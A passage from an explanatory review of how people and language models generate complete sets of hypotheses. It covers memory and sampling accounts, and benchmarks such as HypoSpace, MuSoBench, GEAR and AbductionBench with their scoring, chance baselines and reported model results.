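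This is a good defence of positive testing as a way to check a single hypothesis, but a participant who had written down several rules that fitted 2, 4, 6 would have had a reason to choose a test that could distinguish between them. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues argue that people often test hypotheses one at a time and stop when the evidence for one seems good enough, without directly comparing it with the alternatives.

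### How hypotheses come to mind

The Oklahoma researchers explained short lists as a failure of memory. In their model, each clue in a problem activates the hypotheses a person associates with it, and a hypothesis comes to mind once enough clues have activated it. In an experiment with up to six clues, they estimated that two or three were enough. A hypothesis could therefore come to mind without fitting the remaining clues, so the person would have to check it against them.

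Several experiments supported this two-stage process. In one, participants gave a hypothesis, then looked through a list of other people's wrong answers and picked out any that had crossed their own minds. The researchers estimated that people thought of 1.83 hypotheses on average that did not fit before finding one that did, so only about one idea in three passed the check. Checking was also faster than generating. Each extra clue added about 0.7 seconds when people checked a hypothesis and 1.8 seconds when they came up with one.

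This helps explain why Mehle's participants gave so few wrong answers but missed so many right ones. People can quickly reject an idea that does not fit, but checking the ideas they have does not give them the ones they failed to think of.

If memory is the problem, reminders should help. The researchers asked people to list majors for individual courses, pooled the answers in a computer, and had it suggest majors that people had listed for several of a student's courses. Participants first wrote their own lists, then added any suggestions they found plausible. The students' average score rose from 0.477 to 0.570, and the advisers' from 0.506 to 0.603. They evidently recognised plausible majors that they had failed to recall. The computer's suggestions alone would have scored about as well as the combined lists, and both fell well short of 0.889.

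Later models added more detail about the limits of memory. Dasgupta and colleagues describe several, including one by Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues from 2008. In these models, a problem reminds people of similar past situations. Hypotheses they remember more strongly are more likely to come to mind, and working memory, which holds information in use, limits how many they can consider.

Dasgupta and colleagues object that people can also think of hypotheses they have never met. For example, people who are trying to work out a rule can combine simple conditions into a new one. There are far too many possible combinations for anyone to have stored them all. They propose instead that people move from one hypothesis to another by *sampling*:

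1. Start with some hypothesis, perhaps one that the question suggests.
2. Think of a similar one.
3. If the new hypothesis is at least as probable as the current one, move to it. If it is less probable, move to it only some of the time. A hypothesis half as probable would have a 50% chance.
4. Repeat from the current hypothesis until time or effort runs out.

The chance of moving from hypothesis *h* to a new hypothesis *h*′, given data *d*, is the smaller of 1 and P(*h*′|*d*)/P(*h*|*d*). The person only has to compare two hypotheses at a time, and never has to list the rest. With enough steps, the share of time spent on each hypothesis matches its probability. A person who takes only a few steps mostly visits hypotheses close to the starting point and may never reach others that are just as good.

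An Oklahoma experiment shows this kind of dependence on the starting point. Participants had to work out what "area X" might be, given that most people spent only a short time there, it had unusual smells, and it was open only during business hours. Participants who first heard that it might be a bakery tended to suggest places such as a restaurant or a flower shop. Those who first heard that it might be a dump were more likely to suggest a chemical plant or a sewage works. Gettys and colleagues proposed that the first hypothesis makes people interpret the smells as pleasant or unpleasant, and that they then search their memories for places that match. The sampling account explains the effect by the similarity between each hypothesis and the next.

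Sampling can also explain why people overestimate the completeness of their lists. In the model, the judged probability of a hypothesis is the share of steps spent on it. The judged probabilities of the visited hypotheses therefore always add up to 100%, however many hypotheses remain unvisited.

The same model explains why people judge a category to be more probable when the question names typical members, and less probable when it names unusual ones. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects in the same kind of experiment, as their model predicted. The evidence only partly supported their predictions about time pressure and mental distraction.

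The two accounts may apply to different problems. Most people who list car faults or university majors are recalling things they already know, and the success of the reminders suggests that their difficulty is recalling them. Memory alone seems less able to explain how someone arrives at a new mathematical rule. The accounts are also compatible, since memory could supply the next hypothesis in a chain of samples.

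### Whether people stop too early

Stopping before a list is complete can be reasonable. Gettys and colleagues accept that a practical person ignores improbable hypotheses. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that if thinking of hypotheses takes effort, a rational person will generate only as many as they need for the required accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues also cite evidence that people generate more hypotheses when they are more uncertain. An earlier study by Gettys and Fisher found that people most often added hypotheses when new data counted against the ones they had. The participants seemed to be looking for close competitors to their best idea rather than a complete list.

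Whether this is a sensible way to save effort depends on how much harm a missed hypothesis would do. Suppose another minute of thought gives a mechanic a 5% chance of finding the true fault. The minute is worth spending if missing the fault would waste more than 20 minutes. If the mechanic wrongly believes the chance is only 1%, the minute will seem worth spending only if missing the fault would waste more than 100 minutes.

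The Oklahoma results suggest that people make this kind of mistake. They may sensibly weigh the benefits and drawbacks of searching further but still stop too early by their own standards, because they underestimate how much they have missed. The consequences can be serious. As Gettys (1983) pointed out in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, a decision can be optimal under a person's model of a problem and still be wrong because the model is incomplete.

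Some ways of getting a better list take very little effort. In the area X experiment, the researchers asked some participants for a hypothesis that fitted the clues "for another reason". Among those who managed to think of one, the bias from the first suggestion almost disappeared. They gave more of the less obvious hypotheses and fewer of the obvious ones, but no more overall, perhaps because they were willing to produce only so many.

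## How a test of completeness is built and scored

The Oklahoma researchers could only estimate what share of the possible car faults a mechanic had found, because nobody had a complete list. HypoSpace avoids this difficulty by using problems small enough for a computer to list every admissible answer in advance. Chen and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The test has four parts:

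- a problem, with some observations and a stated hypothesis space
- a complete list of the admissible answers
- a program that checks whether a proposal fits the observations
- a rule for deciding whether two proposals are the same

Programs do all the scoring, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. Chen and colleagues do not claim that HypoSpace measures real scientific discovery. Its problems leave out most of what makes science hard, but they let a tester identify exactly what a reasoner missed.

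### The three tasks

In the causal task, each answer is a causal graph. The checker tests whether the graph would produce the responses in the idealised perturbation data described earlier. Two answers are the same if they have the same arrows between the same named variables. The three standard levels use four, five and six variables.

Adding variables typically makes the admissible set larger, as Chen and colleagues say. They say the same about adding perturbations, but once the variables and the true graph are fixed, another perturbation can only rule graphs out. They also tried a larger causal problem with 160 answers. Perturbing every variable always leaves a number of graphs that is a power of two, which 160 is not, so they must have left some variables unperturbed or restricted the graphs in some other way.

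In the block task, a picture taken from directly above a grid shows which squares have blocks on them, and an answer says how high each stack is. Blocks cannot float, so a stack's height describes it completely. If stacks can be up to K blocks high, each occupied square has K possible heights, and every empty square has a height of zero. The height of one stack places no limit on the others, so the choices multiply:

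number of answers = K × K × … × K = K<sup>c</sup>, where *c* is the number of occupied squares

The three standard levels have one, two and three occupied squares, which give 3, 9 and 27 answers when there are three possible heights. According to the software instructions from Chen and colleagues, the level setting controls the number of blocks visible in the top view. The paper describes the levels as one, two and three "views" from above, but a second view from above would show nothing new. A larger version has 125 answers, which is what three stacks of up to five blocks would give (5³).

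The third task is a simplified problem about inheritance. Each parent and child either has a trait (1) or lacks it (0). An answer is a formula that predicts the child's value from the mother's value *x* and the father's value *y*, using operators such as AND, OR and NOT. For example, "*x* AND *y*" means that the child has the trait only if both parents do. The checker compares the formula's prediction for each observed family with the child's actual value. Harder levels allow more operators, and every level limits how deeply a formula can nest them.

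Chen and colleagues also built a problem from published data on six related yeast genes. The observations record whether yeast survived losing each gene and each of seven pairs. To make the hypotheses countable, the researchers reduced the growth measurements to "viable" or "lethal" and considered only Boolean rules. The hypotheses might therefore not include the real mechanism.

The answer key could contain mistakes, but the design offers some ways to find them. Anyone can compare the number of block stacks listed with K<sup>c</sup>, and the number of causal explanations listed with 2ᵐ when the problem perturbs every variable. Scoring also checks each proposal against the observations, not against the list, so if the list omitted an admissible answer, a reasoner who found all of them would score more than 100%.

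### Scoring a run of proposals

Let N be the number of proposals and M the number of admissible answers. HypoSpace's three scores are:

- validity = (proposals that fit the observations) / N
- uniqueness = (proposals that differ from every earlier proposal) / N
- recovery = (proposals that fit and differ from every earlier proposal) / M

Suppose the picture shows two occupied squares and stacks can be up to three blocks high. Then M = 3² = 9. An imaginary reasoner makes ten proposals, each giving the height of the left stack and then the right.

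| Proposal | Left, right | Fits? | New? | Counts towards recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1, 1 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 2, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 1, 4 | no, too high | yes | no |
| 6 | 1, 2 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0, 2 | no, left square empty | yes | no |
| 9 | 2, 2 | yes | no | no |
| 10 | 2, 1 | yes | yes | yes |

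Eight of the ten proposals fit, so validity is 80%. Seven are new, so uniqueness is 70%. Five both fit and are new, out of nine explanations that fit, so recovery is 5/9, or 56%. The reasoner never proposed (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 1) or (3, 2).

Validity and uniqueness are each easy to maximise alone. Proposing 1, 1 ten times would give 100% validity but only 11% recovery. Ten different wrong answers would give 100% uniqueness and zero recovery. Uniqueness can exceed validity because it also counts wrong answers.

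Recovery also depends on the number of proposals, since N proposals can't find more than N answers. Chen and colleagues usually set N equal to M, so a perfect score is possible only without mistakes or repeats. When N = M and every proposal fits, uniqueness and recovery are necessarily equal, so they don't count as separate findings.

Low validity can also have several causes. Chen and colleagues distinguish outputs that the program cannot read, answers that break the rules of the problem (such as a formula with too many layers), and readable answers that follow the rules but contradict the observations. Only the last kind is a failure to explain the evidence.

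### What chance would achieve

A recovery score means little unless we know how well a reasoner could do by luck. A three-by-three grid with zero to three blocks stacked in each cell has 4⁹, or 262,144, possible arrangements. If 27 of them fit the picture, a random guess has only about one chance in 9,700 of being right.

A more demanding comparison is with an imaginary sampler that always gives an admissible answer, chooses among the M answers with equal probability, and has no memory of earlier choices. The chance that one draw misses a particular answer is 1 − 1/M. The draws are independent, so the chance that all N of them miss it is (1 − 1/M)ᴺ. The same is true of every answer, which gives

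expected recovery = 1 − (1 − 1/M)ᴺ

When N = M and M is large, (1 − 1/M)ᴹ is close to 1/*e*, or about 0.37, so expected recovery is about 63%. With 27 answers and 27 draws, the exact figure is 63.9%. Tripling the draws would raise it to about 95%.

Finding everything takes much longer. If *j* of the 27 answers are still missing, the next draw finds one of them with probability *j*/27, so it takes 27/*j* draws on average to find another. Adding up the waits gives

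27 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/27) ≈ 105 draws

Finding the last answer takes 27 draws on average, and finding the last three takes nearly half of the total. With 160 answers, finding them all takes about 905 draws.

A sampler that sometimes gives inadmissible answers does worse than this. If 80% of its answers are admissible and these are spread evenly over all 27 explanations, it would recover about 56% of them in 27 draws.

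A memoryless sampler recovers fewer answers on average if it prefers some to others. If answer *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, its chance of turning up at least once in N draws is 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ, and expected recovery is the average of this chance over the M answers. Moving some probability from a common answer to a rare one raises the rare answer's chance of turning up more than it lowers the common one's, because the common one would probably have turned up anyway. An even spread therefore gives the highest expected recovery, so no memoryless sampler can average more than 63.9% in 27 draws from 27 answers.

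### A limit for samplers with favourites

Chen and colleagues derive a simple limit on how much a concentrated sampler can find. Suppose that in every draw, K favourite answers together have probability α. (This K has nothing to do with the heights of stacks.) The argument takes three steps:

1. The favourites can contribute at most K different answers, however often they come up.
2. Each draw has a probability of 1 − α of falling outside the favourites, so N draws do so N(1 − α) times on average.
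3. At best, every one of those draws is admissible and different from the others.

The expected number of different admissible answers is therefore at most

K + N(1 − α)

Dividing this by M gives a limit on expected recovery. If a problem has 160 answers and a sampler draws 160 times, with 95% of its probability on ten of those answers, it is expected to find at most 10 + 160 × 0.05 = 18 answers, or 11% of the total. The sampler might never give a wrong answer, so it could get full marks on a test that measured only validity.

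If the ten favourites were equally likely to be drawn, and the other 150 answers were equally likely among themselves, the sampler would find 17.8 answers on average, which is close to the limit. More draws would add answers slowly. After 1,600 draws, ten times as many, the sampler would have found about 72 answers on average, or 45%, whereas one that drew every answer with equal probability would almost certainly have found all 160.

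The derivation assumes that the probabilities stay the same between draws, which may not be true if the reasoner can see its earlier answers. So whether the limit applies depends on how the examiner asks for answers.

### Three ways of asking

An examiner who wants several answers can ask for them in three ways.

With independent draws, the examiner repeats the question without showing the reasoner its earlier answers. This measures how the reasoner's probability is spread across the possible answers. If the number of draws equals the number of valid explanations (N = M), a sampler that picks evenly and ignores its earlier picks would find about 63% of them. That is the right comparison for the reasoner's score, since 100% is not a realistic target.

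In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) used HypoSpace to compare training methods. They sampled repeatedly from each trained model and plotted the number of different admissible answers against the number of samples. This curve gives more information than a single score, but it flattens even for an ideal memoryless sampler, which is equally likely to give any admissible answer on each draw. With 27 answers, that sampler would find 7.8 on average after 9 draws, 17.3 after 27, and 23.5 after 54. If a model's draws are independent, the curve shows that the model favors some answers only if it flattens sooner than this.

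**Draws with a history.** The examiner asks for one answer at a time and includes the earlier answers in each request. A reasoner that can read the list and think of an explanation that isn't on it would find every explanation in M draws. Its score should therefore be compared with 100%, and each repeat is a mistake the reasoner had the information to avoid.

A test can ask for the whole list in one request, so the reasoner has to produce the answers and also decide when to stop. Most of the experiments on people described earlier worked this way. Recovery is the score that matters here, because a short list can be valid and free of repeats. It depends on both finding answers and recognising that some are still missing. Chen and colleagues used this format in a follow-up with 40 admissible formulas, in which one model's output included nine of them and a statement that the list was exhaustive.

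*Before the Action* (2026) also evaluates a complete submission. It has no list of admissible answers, so its rubric rates the breadth of the hypotheses and how much they differ from one another. This can show that a list is narrow or repetitive, but not what share of the possible explanations it contains.

The HypoSpace paper is inconsistent about which of these tests it reports. It describes the proposals as independent samples from a fixed prompt, but its task definitions include earlier proposals in each new request, and a later comparison calls the standard procedure "memory-based". Elsewhere it recommends rejecting duplicates when models repeat themselves, as if the standard procedure had no memory.

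On the problems with 27 block stacks, three models averaged more than 95% recovery in 27 draws. A sampler that draws each answer independently can average at most 63.9%, and even an ideal one would find all 27 in only about one run in 40 billion. The models' earlier answers must therefore have affected their later ones, so 100% is the appropriate comparison for these results.

On the larger problems, two models recovered just over 70% of the 160 causal graphs in 160 draws. If the draws had been independent, this would have been better than an ideal sampler's average of 63%, and would not have been evidence of a failure to explore. But the models had the history of earlier draws available, and more than a quarter of the requests still produced a repeat.

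Showing the model its earlier answers also weakens the link between the paper's theory and its experiments. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour confirms the prediction they derived for concentrated samplers. The models did repeat themselves, but the limit K + N(1 − α) assumes fixed probabilities, and the answer history is meant to change them. A direct test would draw answers without a history, estimate K and α from some of the draws, and check whether the rest stayed within the limit.

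### What counts as a different answer

Uniqueness and recovery both depend on the rule for recognising duplicates. The rule is hard to dispute in the causal and block tasks, because two graphs with different arrows represent different direct influences, and an observer could tell any two arrangements of blocks apart by looking from the side.

The inheritance task is harder because different formulas can make identical predictions. HypoSpace reduces each formula to a canonical form using three rules: the order of an operator's inputs does not matter, repeating an input adds nothing, and brackets make no difference within a series of identical operators. Two formulas count as the same only if their canonical forms match.

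| Pair of formulas | Same predictions? | Same answer in HypoSpace? |
|---|---|---|
| *x* AND *y*; *y* AND *x* | yes | yes |
| *x*; *x* OR *x* | yes | yes |
| *x*; *x* AND (*x* OR *y*) | yes | no |
| NOT (*x* AND *y*); (NOT *x*) OR (NOT *y*) | yes | no |
| *x* AND *y*; *x* OR *y* | no | no |

The count depends heavily on whether the rule counts functions or formulas. Two parents who each have or lack the trait can form four combinations. A complete set of predictions assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so 2⁴ = 16 functions are possible. Observing one family settles the prediction for one combination and leaves three open, so 2³ = 8 functions fit. In the follow-up with one observation, Chen and colleagues count 40 admissible answers, an average of five formulas for each function.

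One objection is that most of these 40 are rewordings. Observing every combination of parents would leave only one function, but it might still leave many formulas that no further observation of parents and children could distinguish. The scores can also be misleading. Suppose each of the eight functions had five formulas. A reasoner who gave one formula for every function would cover every possible set of predictions but score 20%. Another who gave all five formulas for four of the functions would score 50%, despite missing half of the possible sets of predictions.

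Formulas with the same predictions can describe different mechanisms, and Chen and colleagues call their canonical form "mechanistic". Suppose each operator stands for a molecular step. The formula "*x*" has no steps, while "*x* AND (*x* OR *y*)" has two. Under the longer formula, the trait would disappear if a biologist blocked the OR step so that it always gave 0. The shorter formula has no such step. The two formulas are therefore different hypotheses about the inside of the cell, even though they make the same predictions for every family. Many of the signalling networks discussed earlier differed in the same way.

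The reply is sound in principle, but HypoSpace's rule doesn't follow it consistently. If formulas describe mechanisms, "*x* OR *x*" could represent a gene with a backup copy, and "*x*" a gene without one. Disabling one copy would remove the trait only in the second case, yet HypoSpace treats the two formulas as the same answer. Its count of 40 is therefore the number of formulas that remain distinct under three particular rules of algebra, which is neither the number of different predictions nor the number of different mechanisms.

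The task still has some use, because a reasoner who knows the rules can try to find all 40. But a reasoner who doesn't know them might sensibly leave out longer versions of a formula it has already given, and lose marks for it. Reporting recovery separately for functions and formulas would show how much of a low score comes from missing predictions and how much from missing rewordings. In GEAR, He and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing hypotheses by their predictions on new inputs, though this ignores differences in mechanism.

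Explanations written in ordinary language have no canonical form, so the examiner needs some other way to compare them. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on explanations of unexpected findings in biology. Each explanation was a chain of causes from an initial molecular event to the observed result. The first method compared the words in two explanations, giving more weight to rare words. The second compared their embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. In the third, a language model judged whether the two mechanisms were the same.

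Byun and colleagues tested which differences each method detects by making controlled changes to the explanations. When they changed only the wording, all three methods correctly treated the two versions as the same. They then replaced the first step in the chain, which by their definition creates a different mechanism. The language model classified 83% of these pairs as different, compared with 8% for embeddings and none for word comparison. A method that misses such changes would count ten explanations with ten different starting causes as one.

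The language model's verdicts also depended on its instructions. Without criteria for what makes two mechanisms the same, it classified 38% of the pairs with a new first step as different. With instructions to compare the starting event, the route and the outcome separately, it classified 96% of them as different. It classified pairs with a new middle step as different much less often, only 21% of the time even with the detailed instructions.

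A canonical form also guarantees two kinds of consistency that separate comparisons do not. If explanations A and B have the same canonical form, and so do B and C, then A and C must have it too. The order in which a program compares two explanations also can't affect the result, whereas reversing the order changed the language model's verdict on 5.6% of the controlled pairs.

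## What the tests found in language models

Chen and colleagues ran HypoSpace on seven language models dating from May 2024 to August 2025. Five were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The other two, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, normally answer straight away. Newer models have superseded all seven, so their scores are more useful for studying how models fail at this kind of problem than for judging what the best models can do now.

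The table gives the average share of admissible answers that each model recovered at the hardest standard level of each task.

| Model | Version | Causal graphs, six variables | Block stacks, 27 answers | Inheritance formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 99.2% | 95.1% | 47.4% |
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 36.5% |
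| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 51.1% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.0% |

Four models beat the ideal memoryless sampler's 63% on the graphs and blocks, and the top three came close to 100%.

The models with low scores failed in different ways. About 73% of the graphs that GPT-4o proposed fitted the observations, but only 7% both fitted and were new. Only 19% of its block arrangements fitted the picture. About 98% of DeepSeek-R1's graphs fitted the observations, but 19% were repeats. Claude Opus 4 seldom repeated a graph that fitted, but 41% of its graphs were not valid.

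### Larger sets

The top three models did so well on graphs and blocks that Chen and colleagues gave them two larger problems. Every proposal from all three models was valid, but recovery fell.

| Model | 160 causal graphs | 125 block arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok-4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |

Grok-4 was the worst of the three on the graphs and the best on the blocks, so neither score seems to measure a general ability to search. It also scored below the 63% expected from an ideal sampler with no memory on the graphs. Access to its earlier answers did not make up for its tendency to repeat them.

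"Mode collapse", Chen and colleagues' term for these results, seems too strong. Grok-4 found nearly all 27 arrangements of blocks in the smaller problem and 99 of 125 in the larger one, so it found more explanations but a smaller share of them. GPT-4o's results on the six-variable graphs show concentration much more clearly, because most of its proposals were valid graphs that it had already given.

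### Wrong answers and repeated answers

The inheritance task was the hardest for most models. The number of proposals equalled the number of admissible formulas, so the published scores are enough to divide each model's proposals into three groups.

| Model, hardest formulas | Valid and new | Valid but repeated | Not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 17.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.4% | 4.8% | 47.8% |
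| Grok-4 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.0% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.8% | 13.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 54.0% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.0% | 55.6% | 33.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama had the highest validity of the seven models but the lowest recovery. Ranking the models only by whether their formulas fit the data would have put these two first.

The paper's main finding is that validity often stays high while recovery falls. That describes GPT-4o and Llama fairly well here, but the five reasoning models lost more of their score to invalid formulas than to repeats. Some of these invalid formulas may result from exploration, because a model that avoids repeating itself uses up the easy formulas sooner and may then try longer ones that break the limit on nesting. Chen and colleagues found both rule violations and formulas that contradicted the observations among the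 stronger models' errors.

The chance baseline has to allow for these errors. Suppose a sampler makes as many proposals as there are answers, and a fraction *v* of them are valid. If each valid proposal is equally likely to be any of the answers, regardless of earlier proposals, the sampler would recover about 1 − *e*<sup>−*v*</sup> of the answers. At GPT-5's validity of 65%, this is 48%, the same share that GPT-5 recovered. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 47%, slightly more than the 40% or so expected at its validity. GPT-4o recovered 14%, far less than the nearly half expected at its validity.

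### Six yeast genes

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on the yeast data mentioned earlier. Each of the six genes can be working or missing, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The 13 experiments (six with one gene removed and seven with two) settle the prediction for only 13 of them and leave 51 open. If any rule were allowed, 2⁵¹ rules (more than two thousand trillion) would fit the data. The actual set of admissible rules was tiny by comparison, so the researchers must have allowed only certain forms of rule.

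They started with the single-gene results and counted how many rules still fitted as they added results for pairs. Since the order could matter, they did this for every possible selection of pairs and took the average. The set of rules shrank, but one pair reduced it much more than the others. Yeast can survive without gene E or without gene F but not without both, which geneticists call *synthetic lethality*. That result eliminated every rule under which the cell could live without both genes.

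The paper's introduction refers to over 100 hypotheses, but the scores point to a final set of only seven. Apart from 0% and 100%, every score is a multiple of one-seventh: 85.7% is six-sevenths, 71.4% is five-sevenths and 57.1% is four-sevenths. A set of 100 or more would be very unlikely to produce this pattern for so many models. The larger figure probably describes the set before all the results for pairs were included. On that reading, each model made seven proposals, with these results:

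| Model | Proposals that fitted | Different proposals | Rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Grok-4 | 7 | 7 | 7 of 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 6 | 6 of 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 6 | none |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 5 | none |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 4 | none |

An ideal sampler with no memory would find between four and five of the seven rules on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern of high validity and limited recovery persists on real genetic data, but this case gives that conclusion little support. The four models whose rules fitted missed at most one, and the other three recovered none because none of their rules fitted. With only seven rules to find, a single repeat lowers recovery from 100% to 86%.

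### Asking for the whole list at once

In HypoSpace, models normally give one answer at a time. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, instead asked models for every answer in a single response, then had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

The MuSoBench benchmark has 1,000 problems about timetables and 700 about *subset sums*. In a timetable problem, the task is to find every schedule that avoids clashes between courses, teachers and rooms. In a subset-sum problem, it is to find every group of numbers in a set that adds up to a target. For the numbers 1 to 5 and a target of 6, the complete answer is 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 1 + 2 + 3. A program found all the solutions in advance, and the researchers checked them by hand.

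Guan and colleagues compared short reasoning, in which an ordinary model briefly thinks step by step, with the long reasoning of models trained to explore and reconsider. They used three pairs: Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and on; DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1; and GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Only the first pair is the same model in two modes, so the length of the reasoning may not explain all of the difference in the other two.

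On the timetables, models recovered more solutions and were less overconfident with long reasoning. With short reasoning, stated confidence exceeded recovery by an average of more than 78 percentage points for all three models. With long reasoning, the gap fell below 10 points for o4-mini but stayed above 56 points for the two open models. The short-reasoning models stayed confident as the problems became harder and their recovery dropped, while the long-reasoning models became less confident.

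The gap may partly reflect an ambiguity in the question, since a model's stated confidence could refer to whether its listed answers are correct rather than whether the list is complete. Qwen3-8B's results with long reasoning suggest that this distinction matters. On subset sums, it recovered 21% of the solutions and the average gap was 68 points, so its stated confidence was probably close to 90%, far above its recovery but near the 86% of its answers that were valid. On timetables, its confidence was probably about 87%, which was too high on either reading, because only 55% of its answers were valid and it recovered 10% of the solutions.

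Asking models to reconsider had little effect. They discovered new solutions at a rate of at most 0.3% with short reasoning and about 3% with long reasoning. Guan and colleagues had more success with short-reasoning models when they told them in the prompt that there might be other solutions, which indicates what kind of mistake to look for.

### Pooling 32 runs

Guan and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B 32 times on each problem, with long reasoning, and combined all the different answers.

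| | Timetables: valid | Timetables: recovered | Subset sums: valid | Subset sums: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 54.9% | 10.0% | 86.0% | 21.2% |
| The run with median confidence | 59.1% | 19.8% | 92.1% | 33.3% |
| All 32 runs combined | 74.0% | 49.6% | 72.8% | 51.4% |

On the timetables, combining the 32 runs raised recovery from 10% to 50%. Choosing only the run with the median confidence raised it to 20%, a larger gain than selecting a typical run should produce. Some ordinary runs may have broken off without a usable answer, and this selection may have avoided them. If so, the increase from 20% to 50% is a better estimate of what the model gained by searching more widely.

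The 32 runs together found half of the solutions, which is also much less than independent searches should find. If each run had an independent 10% chance of finding each timetable, together they would have found about 97%. Either the runs kept returning the same timetables, or some problems were so hard that hardly any run succeeded. Pooling the Oklahoma participants' lists had a similar limitation.

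### Scoring diversity without an answer key

All these recovery scores require a complete list of admissible answers, but GEAR, which He and colleagues published in September 2025, does not. It scores a set of hypotheses on whether each one fits the observations, how many new inputs it makes predictions for, and how much the hypotheses' predictions for those inputs differ.

To measure the disagreement in the paper's small example, the examiner takes two hypotheses that fit the observations and compares their predictions for the inputs 0, 1 and 2.

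| Input | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The first hypothesis could be "add one" and the second "add one, but never go above 2". GEAR's first measure of diversity, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input:

γ = (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 4/3

The lowest possible value is 1, when all the hypotheses agree everywhere. The highest is the number of hypotheses, when no two ever agree. The second measure, β, compares hypotheses in pairs. These two make four different predictions between them, counting each combination of input and output once, and they share two of those. The dissimilarity is therefore

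β = 1 − 2/4 = 1/2

With more than two hypotheses, β is the average over all the pairs.

These measures can reveal when a model restates one idea, but not how many explanations it has missed. Two hypotheses that disagree about every input get the highest possible scores for a pair, whether they are the only explanations or there are thousands more. The scores also depend on which inputs the examiner tries. If the examiner tried only 0 and 1, the two hypotheses discussed earlier would look identical.

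He and colleagues tested nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, on 1,500 problems from four existing benchmarks. Each problem requires the model to infer a rule from a few examples, such as how one list of numbers becomes another. Each request showed the model its earlier hypotheses and asked for a new one. The run ended at the third bad hypothesis. A hypothesis was bad if the program could not run it, if it contradicted an example, or if it matched earlier hypotheses on at least 80% of the test inputs.

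Nine models, each given 1,500 problems, produced 50,340 hypotheses, but only 17,835 (35%) fitted the examples. If each of the 13,500 runs ended with its third bad hypothesis, 40,500 hypotheses were bad and 9,840, fewer than one per run, both fitted and were sufficiently new. o1 and o4-mini did much better than the others, with about two to four more fitting hypotheses per problem. Among the open models, size made little difference to diversity. The fitting hypotheses from Llama 3.3 70B had lower β scores than those from two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

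### How many good hypotheses a single-answer key rejects

Existing benchmarks normally grade a hypothesis by checking it against examples the model has not seen. In the same way, He and colleagues checked the 17,835 hypotheses that fitted the original examples, using one to four hidden examples each time. They conclude that benchmarks with a single correct answer reject about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses.

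"Equally plausible" here means only that the hypotheses fit the same examples, and some may have been poor explanations. The rejected hypotheses contradicted the hidden examples, so someone who had all the data would be right to reject them. But the models had not seen the hidden examples, so this marking penalises them for failing to guess which admissible rule the examiner had in mind.

Hidden examples did not always narrow the hypotheses to one rule either. He and colleagues used four of them on a benchmark where the rule decides whether a collection of objects turns something on or off. The hypotheses that passed still made an average of about 1.5 different predictions for each new input. A test with hidden examples can therefore reject rules that fitted everything the model saw and still accept several that disagree with each other.

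### Newer models and a single reference answer

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on 27 datasets ranging from everyday stories to medical diagnosis and computer failures. In some tasks the model chooses an explanation from a list, and in others it writes its own.

Language models scored much lower at writing an explanation than at choosing one. On a dataset of short stories with a missing event, the average score was 84.5% for choosing and 38.2% for writing. On a second dataset about cause and effect, the scores were 82.8% and 47.5%. Some of this difference probably comes from the marking. Another language model compared each written explanation with a reference answer, so a different explanation that also fitted the story could have counted as wrong. Even so, a system can choose well without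 being able to write an explanation. Jev, a decision system that cannot write explanations, chose correctly 88% of the time on the cause-and-effect questions.

In another task, models had to identify the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven runs changed from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and two changed from correct to wrong. GPT-5.6-Luna was right 24% of the time after the first turn and 30% at the end, so it did not correct most of its wrong first answers. Salimi and colleagues turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning for this task, so the models might revise their answers more often in normal use.

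These results don't measure whether a model finds every admissible explanation. AbductionBench gives full marks for one explanation per problem if it matches the key, and no credit for any others. It therefore doesn't show whether models from 2026 find more of the admissible explanations than GPT-5 did. Hou and Tang still found in November 2026 that models have default answers to puzzles with several correct solutions.

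### Where the results agree and conflict

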